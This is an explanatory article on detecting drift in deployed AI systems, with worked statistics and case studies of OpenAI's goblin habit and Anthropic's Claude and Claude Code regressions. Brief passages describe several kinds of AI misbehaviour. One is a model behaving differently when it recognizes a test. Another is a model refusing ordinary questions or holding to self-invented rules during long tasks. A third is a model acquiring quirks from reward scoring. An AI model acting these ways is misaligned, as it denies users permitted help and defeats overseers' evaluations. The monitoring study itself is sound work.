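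The audit also needs some unmarked claims, because precision doesn't count the frauds that the classifier misses. If customers always submit 100 fraudulent claims a day, the number missed has risen from 20 to 50. Staff who check 20 unmarked claims a day would find about 33 missed frauds a month, up from 13.

Such monitoring is far from routine, even in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

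### When unlabelled data can help

Unlabelled data can reveal something about accuracy, but only in combination with an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the correct answer to each one doesn't. If the model hasn't changed either, a team can use its old labels to estimate the new error rate. Suppose earlier checks found errors in 10% of billing answers and 2% of all others. If billing questions rise from 20% to 35% of traffic, the expected error rate rises from 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%) to 4.8% (0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 2%). The calculation fails if errors become more common within a topic, or if customers ask about a product that wasn't on sale when the team collected its labels. Dolin and colleagues call the assumption that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed "typically unverifiable in practice without explicit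 testing".

Under label shift, the share of fraudulent claims changes, but fraudulent claims look the same as before and so do honest ones. The classifier should then keep marking 80% of fraudulent claims and 20 in 900, or 2.2%, of honest ones. If a share π of claims is fraudulent, the marked share is

0.80π + 0.022(1 − π).

If the classifier starts marking 14% of claims, solving for π gives about 15%, so fraud has become more common. If it keeps marking 10%, the solution is 10%, which implies that nothing has changed. That conclusion would have been wrong in the example where precision fell to 50%, because the classifier had become worse at telling fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

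Some methods assume instead that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Its average confidence is then an estimate of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues object that such assumptions are "difficult to validate", so their prediction-powered monitoring uses some human labels.

### Same separate scores, different relation

A model can lose its calibration while its average confidence still equals its accuracy. Suppose a technical support system answers half its questions with a stated confidence of 95% and half with 65%. At first each group's accuracy matches its stated confidence, so 80% of all answers are right. Later, 80% of the answers in each group are right.

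| | High-confidence answers | Low-confidence answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a day | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors at first | 250 | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Errors later | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The distribution of confidence and the overall accuracy haven't changed, so even a team that labelled a random sample every day and plotted both would see two flat lines. But if the company sends high-confidence answers straight to customers and has staff check the rest, customers now receive four times as many unchecked errors.

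The team would catch this by plotting accuracy separately for each level of confidence. Among 50 high-confidence answers, it would find about ten errors instead of two or three. It could also plot the correlation between confidence and correctness, which falls from 0.375 to zero.

Some changes of this kind can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 200 requests a day that it should refuse, and software marks these as forbidden. At first the assistant refuses 150 of the forbidden requests and 30 ordinary questions each day. A few months later it refuses 30 forbidden requests and 150 ordinary questions. The dashboard still shows 200 forbidden requests and 180 refusals a day, but a table of refusals by type of request would show that most of the refused requests are now ordinary questions.

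A dashboard with 50 scores has 1,225 pairs, and charting every correlation with three-sigma limits would add about 1,200 false flags a year. It makes more sense to chart only the relations that a decision depends on, such as the one between confidence and correctness when confidence determines which answers staff check. A kernel test on all the scores together covers every pair at once but is less sensitive to a change in any one pair.

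The correlation between two variables can also stay the same while the relation between them changes. Matejka and Fitzmaurice made two data sets with the same overall correlation of +0.81. In one, the points rise along a single band; in the other, they fall into several groups, each with a strongly negative correlation. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, is one reason to look at segments separately.

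### A change confined to one segment

The overall mean is a poor detector of changes in small segments. Measure a score in standard deviations from its reference mean, and suppose that in a fraction f of the traffic the average moves by d while the rest stays the same. The new overall mean is

(1 − f) × 0 + f × d = fd.

The mean of n independent outputs has a standard error of about 1/√n. It therefore takes

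fd = 3/√n, or n = (3/(fd))²

outputs before the expected change equals three standard errors. Halving the size of the segment quadruples the number of outputs needed.

If the team charts the segment alone, it needs only (3/d)² outputs from that segment. Collecting them takes (3/d)²/f outputs of total traffic, so pooling all outputs multiplies the wait by 1/f. The table shows the total traffic needed when d is 0.5.

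| Segment's share of traffic | All traffic pooled | Segment charted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 36 |
| 20% | 900 | 180 |
| 5% | 14,400 | 720 |
| 1% | 360,000 | 3,600 |

At 10,000 outputs a day, the last row means 36 days of pooled data, or about nine hours if the team charts the segment separately. A shift of half a standard deviation would raise the refusal rate from 1.8% to about 8.4%. In a segment with 100 questions a day, refusals would rise from about two a day to eight, while the shop's total would rise from 180 to 187. The normal formula is only rough for such rare events, so the team might wait a week, when the segment would have about 59 refusals instead of 13.

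With 100 segments, the limit has to rise from 3 to about 4.2 standard errors to keep the total false alarm rate the same. This doubles the traffic needed in the last row to about 7,100 outputs, still a fiftieth of the pooled figure. Any movement in a segment with 1% of the traffic, including slow drift, is a tenth as large on the overall chart as on the segment's own chart, measured in standard errors.

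Changes in two segments can also cancel each other out. Suppose half of the shop's questions concern deliveries and half concern products, and the assistant refuses 1.8% of each. Over 60 days, the refusal rate rises to 2.8% for deliveries and falls to 0.8% for products. The assistant still refuses 180 questions a day. Because the refusal marker is a yes-or-no score, its distribution is also unchanged, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the pooled marker would detect nothing. On separate charts, daily refusals rise from 90 to 140 for deliveries and fall from 90 to 40 for products, a change of more than five standard deviations in each.

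Opposite movements in a score such as length usually change its spread. If half the answers get longer by half a standard deviation and the other half get shorter by the same amount, the mean doesn't change but the variance rises by 25%. For 1,000 outputs with normally distributed lengths, that increase is more than five times the standard error of the variance.

Charts by segment help only if the team defined the right segments in advance. If the assistant gets worse only for customers who write in a regional dialect, charts by product and country may dilute the change almost as much as the overall chart does. Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can mask a decline in particular groups of patients, and they regard finding the most affected groups as an open problem. A team could look for unexpected segments by using software to group similar questions, then comparing each group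 with the reference window. It should then confirm any findings on new data, because with enough groups some will differ by chance.

### Same scores, different meaning

Suppose 500 customers a day ask whether to repair or replace a broken appliance. Over three months, the share of them the assistant advises to repair falls from 70% to 30%. The answers are as long and polite as before, and a judge that grades clarity and tone gives them the same grades. Because answers with opposite advice get the same scores, no statistic computed from those scores can detect the change.

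Detecting this change requires a score for the advice itself. A judge model could label each answer "repair", "replace" or "neither", and the team could chart the counts. The daily count of "repair" labels would fall from 350 to 150, a large drop given its standard deviation of about ten. A probe set that asks for one of two options would also detect the change, but a system that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so stable probe results don't guarantee stable behaviour with customers.

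Both approaches require someone to have thought of the question in advance. Embeddings offer broader coverage because the team doesn't have to name the change it is looking for. But the test by Rauba and colleagues can detect a reversal of advice only if the reversal changes the similarities between answers, and whether it does depends on the embedding model. The team can check this by writing 50 pairs of answers that give opposite advice and 50 pairs that give the same advice in different words. If the embedding model gives both sets similarity scores that are equally high, it is no use for detecting reversals.

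Even with a good embedding, a test can miss a change if it combines the similarities badly. Suppose the assistant originally recommends repair and replacement equally often, then switches entirely to replacement. For simplicity, let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same advice and 0 if they don't. Rauba and colleagues' test compares pairs within the old set with pairs made of one old and one new answer. Half of the old pairs agree, and so do half of the mixed pairs, because the new answer always recommends replacement and the old one does so half the time. The two sets of similarities have the same distribution, so the test can't detect the switch.

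The maximum mean discrepancy also uses pairs within the new set, where every pair agrees. Its value is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, well above zero. Rauba and colleagues' test would also detect the change if the team swapped the two sets, so it is worth running in both directions.

Rauba and colleagues also found that longer prompts made changes harder to detect, and that the size and statistical significance of a difference depended on the embedding. Measures based on overlapping words reacted strongly to small changes in wording and were less reliable. A team should choose its embedding before monitoring starts and keep the same version. If a provider updates the embedding model, the team has to recompute the embeddings for the reference window, or the update will look like a shift.

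### Nearest-neighbour tests

A nearest-neighbour test is another way to compare two sets of embeddings. The software pools the reference and current answers, then finds each answer's nearest neighbour, which is the other answer most similar to it. If the distributions differ, the nearest neighbours tend to come from the same window more often than expected by chance.

The classic version, which Norbert Henze published in 1988, counts matches in both windows. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count only reference answers whose neighbours are also reference answers. With n₁ reference answers, n answers in total and k neighbours for each, the expected count when nothing has changed is

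k × n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1).

For 250 answers in each window and one neighbour each, this is about 125.

Zakharov and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data with between 2 and 2,500 dimensions and 250 points in each sample. When the second sample had a different mean, a kernel test and a classical test of means did better than the new method. When the second sample was more spread out, the new method did best, and Henze's method lost almost all its ability to detect the change.

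This failure occurs because, in many dimensions, widely scattered points are far from each other as well as from the centre. Nearly every reference point's nearest neighbour is then another reference point, which gives about 250 matches instead of 125. The scattered points' nearest neighbours are also reference points, which lie closer to the centre, so the current window has no matches instead of 125. Henze's total adds the two counts, so it is about 250 with or without the change.

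By the same reasoning, the new version would miss a change that makes the current answers more alike. The reference answers would then be the scattered ones, and their matches would fall towards zero, but the test rejects only when the count is unusually high. Zakharov and colleagues did not try this case. An assistant could realistically settle into a narrower range of answers over time, so a team should set both lower and upper limits on the count or repeat the test with the windows swapped.

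Zakharov and colleagues compared abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, and most of the tests distinguished them with moderate sample sizes. However, the new method's formula for the false alarm rate was inaccurate on these embeddings, so the researchers had to calibrate it by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the two samples. Slow drift in one assistant would probably produce a much smaller difference, so the experiment doesn't show how early such a test would detect it.

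Shuffling individual answers also assumes that they are independent. The shop's answers aren't, so the team should shuffle whole days instead.

Embedding tests also become less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows. If the dimensions are independent and equally variable, the number of outputs a test needs to detect a given distance between two means grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. A test on embeddings with 1,000 dimensions would then need about ten times as many outputs as a test on embeddings with ten. Embedding tests are therefore best at finding unexpected changes that affect many outputs, while a specific score is better for a change the team already worries about.

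### Changes in order and repetition

Most summaries ignore the order of outputs within a window, so they can't show a change in that order. Suppose refusals average 180 a day in the reference window, and in a later month they rise steadily from 150 a day to 210. The average for that month is also 180, even though the assistant refuses 40% more questions a day at the end than at the start. A chart of daily figures would show the rise.

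The order of responses can also change within a day without changing the daily count of refusals. If the assistant refuses 1.8% of questions independently, about three of the day's 180 refusals will come immediately after another refusal. If the 180 refusals start to come in pairs, perhaps because the document search fails for a few seconds at a time, about 90 will.

Repetition across answers is similarly hard to see from individual scores. Suppose the assistant used to write a new answer for every customer and now picks from 500 stock texts that resemble its old answers. Each text has a typical length and grade, so the distributions of length and grade barely change. But a random sample of 200 answers contains 19,900 pairs, and about 40 of those pairs will be identical if the assistant uses all 500 texts equally often.

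Software can count exact duplicates with little computation, and embeddings can find texts that differ only in a name or an order number. Henze's nearest-neighbour test would also give a strong signal, because nearly every current answer would have a copy in the same window. A reviewer who reads five answers a day would probably not notice for weeks, because only one in 500 random pairs of answers matches.

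## Three documented shifts in deployed language models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes in their models that reached customers before the companies understood them. Both companies have far more traffic than the online shop in the earlier examples, but user complaints prompted each investigation.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming, because the words are harmless as metaphors and a rare word that becomes 2.75 times as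 common is usually still rare.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and both staff and users noticed. This time OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. The personality, called Nerdy, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins 78 times as often as other responses.

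The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a type of training in which software scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get a higher score than other answers to the same problem on the measure meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used this score only with the Nerdy setting, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures without the setting grew by nearly the same proportion. One likely reason is that the model's own outputs later became training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

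OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the faulty score and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

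OpenAI hasn't published how common the word was. Suppose one response in 10,000 contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1. A 175% rise adds 1.75 such responses per 10,000, and the expected increase in a sample of n responses reaches three standard errors when

0.000175n = 3√(0.0001n), or n ≈ 29,000.

The sample would contain about eight mentions of "goblin" instead of three. The shop would need three days to collect that many answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to a company figure repeated in Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Even if each user received only one response a week, ChatGPT would produce 29,000 responses in about 35 seconds. Detecting the smaller rise in "gremlin" from the same starting rate would take about 330,000 responses, or about seven minutes.

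A chart of response length would have been useless here. If a goblin metaphor adds ten words to a response, the average length across all responses rises by 0.00175 words. With a standard deviation of 100 words, that increase would reach three standard errors only after about 29 billion responses. The variance, skewness and kurtosis of length would hardly change either, because a response that is ten words longer is not unusual.

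Nobody would have thought to put "goblin" on a dashboard, but software could compare the frequency of every word with its frequency in the reference window. If it checked 50,000 words and kept the chance of any false flag at 5%, it would need about 110,000 responses to detect a rise of this size, which is still a tiny sample for ChatGPT. Interpreting the results would be harder, because a new model probably changes the frequency of many harmless words at once. A separate list of flagged words for each personality would have helped, since "goblin" would have stood out under Nerdy.

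### Faulty servers behind Claude

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users soon reported worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company found these early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

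By then two more bugs were active, introduced by deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Whether this second bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

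Anthropic didn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. If their quality grade fell by one standard deviation, the average over all traffic would fall by only 0.008 standard deviations when 0.8% of answers were misrouted. By the dilution formula from the previous section, the team would need (3/0.008)², or about 140,000, graded outputs to see a three-standard-error drop. Grading them by hand at three minutes each would take about 7,000 hours. At 16%, (3/0.16)², or about 350, outputs would be enough, but the rate was that high only in the worst hour.

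Charting grades by server type would have made the error much easier to detect. The team would have needed nine graded outputs from misrouted requests, which it could expect to find among about 1,100 requests. Counting the short requests that arrived at long-input servers would have been better still, because it would have revealed the error without any grading. But this count is easy to suggest in hindsight, and a team can't chart every possible mismatch.

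The errors were also unevenly distributed, which the average did not show. A conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there, so some customers got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Their reports therefore contradicted each other and pointed to no single cause. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Because errors clustered within conversations, the 140,000 figure would also be too low if several of the graded outputs came from the same conversation.

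Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its tests missed the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Despite both problems, software could have counted server mismatches or unexpected characters without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

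Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. The extent of the damage remained uncertain. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), stated on 9 September that the token-selection bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, the postmortem said only that this was possible, because engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model.

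### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. The last column of the table lists figures that might have revealed each change.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Where it applied | Figure that might have moved |
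|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Length of reasoning |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after an hour idle | Cache misses in resumed sessions |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | All users of the newest models | Answer length, scores on a broad set of coding tasks |

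A programmer who resumed an old session on 1 April could have encountered both of the first two changes. None of the three was active on 12 April, and the third began on 16 April. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

Anthropic chose the lower effort setting deliberately and announced it inside the product. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results but much shorter waits. A monitoring chart could have confirmed that the model was reasoning less, but Anthropic already knew that and had instead misjudged how much users would mind.

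The second change was a bug that got past code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic normally caches text it has already processed, and it believes that the missing reasoning forced its servers to process much of that text again, using up customers' allowances faster. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have shown a jump on 26 March.

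The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of coding tasks, a daily run of 50 tasks has a standard error of up to 5.7 percentage points, so a three-point fall is only about half a standard error. An outside project that tracked Claude Code in January 2026 used a sample of this size. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, acknowledged a separate two-day fault from that month on Hacker News. In the same discussion, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would reduce the standard error to one point or less, so a three-point fall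 would be about three or four standard errors.

### One customer's logs

At least one customer had a metric that changed. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from one person's logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, whose job title appears in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

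The most useful figure is the number of files Claude read for each file it edited, which fell from an average of 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. A careful programmer looks at related code before changing anything, and the drop suggests that Claude was doing so less. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

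| Week starting | Reads per edit | Change that Anthropic confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model starts to choose how long it reasons |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning-deletion bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

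InfoQ judges that the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes in Anthropic's account, but the timing doesn't fit well. Most of the fall came before the first change took effect on 4 March, and the logs end on 1 April, before the third began.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, confirmed that from the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, the model set the length of its own reasoning. This change could have contributed to the customer's decline. He also confirmed the lower effort setting, which he dated to 3 March. But he rejected the audit's main claim, that reasoning had decreased and work had worsened when a feature removed reasoning from the transcripts. He said the feature only hid the reasoning from view. He did not confirm that either change had caused the decline.

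The customer's work had changed too. They ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Different projects could need different amounts of reading. The reference window was also poor, because most of the January logs were lost and the remaining "good" period lasted only two weeks, during which the ratio fell from 21.8 to 5.2. Some of the audit's other totals look unreliable. It lists 1,498 requests to Anthropic's servers for all of February, but its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone.

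Two of its most striking figures are weak evidence. The first comes from a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to the problem and added phrases as new incidents occurred, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because it didn't exist yet. The second figure is how often Claude admitted to poor work. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, has argued that such admissions prove nothing, because a model nearly always apologizes after a failed session, even if its decision was right. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports his argument in connection with later complaints about Claude.

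The fall in reads per edit is still large enough to be worth investigating. A small probe set of coding tasks would have shown whether the ratio also fell when the work stayed the same.

### Abrupt causes and gradual complaints

Nearly every one of these causes took effect on a particular day. The goblin habit grew during training, but it reached the public in steps, one with each model release. Complaints built up slowly because the changes started at different times and affected different people, and because one bad answer rarely convinces anyone that a model has got worse. Marking every release and configuration change on the charts would help reviewers look for steps. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August 2025 but didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change, because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

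A fourth investigation found something closer to a real gradual shift. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's Codex complained of declining quality, although the company's main product metrics showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported no single large cause. One bug, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If quality fell by one standard deviation in those sessions, the team would need at least 1.4 million graded sessions to detect the drop in the overall average.

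The gradual part came from how people used the tool. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. A growing share of sessions included compaction, and tests confirmed that performance got worse with each compaction. Average quality could therefore have fallen even if the model and software had stayed the same. A chart of quality by number of compactions would separate this effect from a change in the model, much as reweighting by topic did for the shop's refusals.

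Users contributed to all these investigations because they notice problems that nobody has defined in advance. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples people submitted allowed it to identify the Claude Code problems. But early complaints are hard to interpret, as the company found in both of its cases, and waiting for more can alienate users. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

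User reports also depend on someone seeing the outputs. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user's warning that in automated pipelines, drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The shop's fraud classifier has a similar problem, since nobody complains about fraud it misses.

More recent reports don't add another well-documented case of gradual shift. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers. According to Infobae, the average answer on a set of health questions shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, while factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. As with GPT-4 in 2023, a chart of answer length would have shown the shorter answers but not the rise in errors. This change wasn't gradual, though, because it came from a single announced update, and OpenAI published the results the same day.

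In late November 2026, several users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic denied any intent and blamed ordinary errors and excessive caution, such as Claude sticking too rigidly to rules it had made up during long tasks. Without dated measurements, these complaints don't establish that Claude's behaviour had changed.

The published cases are also a selected sample. Companies tend to write long explanations after many customers have complained. They rarely report a shift that an automated flag catches within an hour, and they can't report one that nobody notices. We therefore can't determine from these cases how often monitoring works, or whether users generally detect changes sooner than flags do. An operator can avoid the same bias in its own records by logging every confirmed shift, including those flagged and fixed the same day, and noting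 what detected each one and how long detection took.
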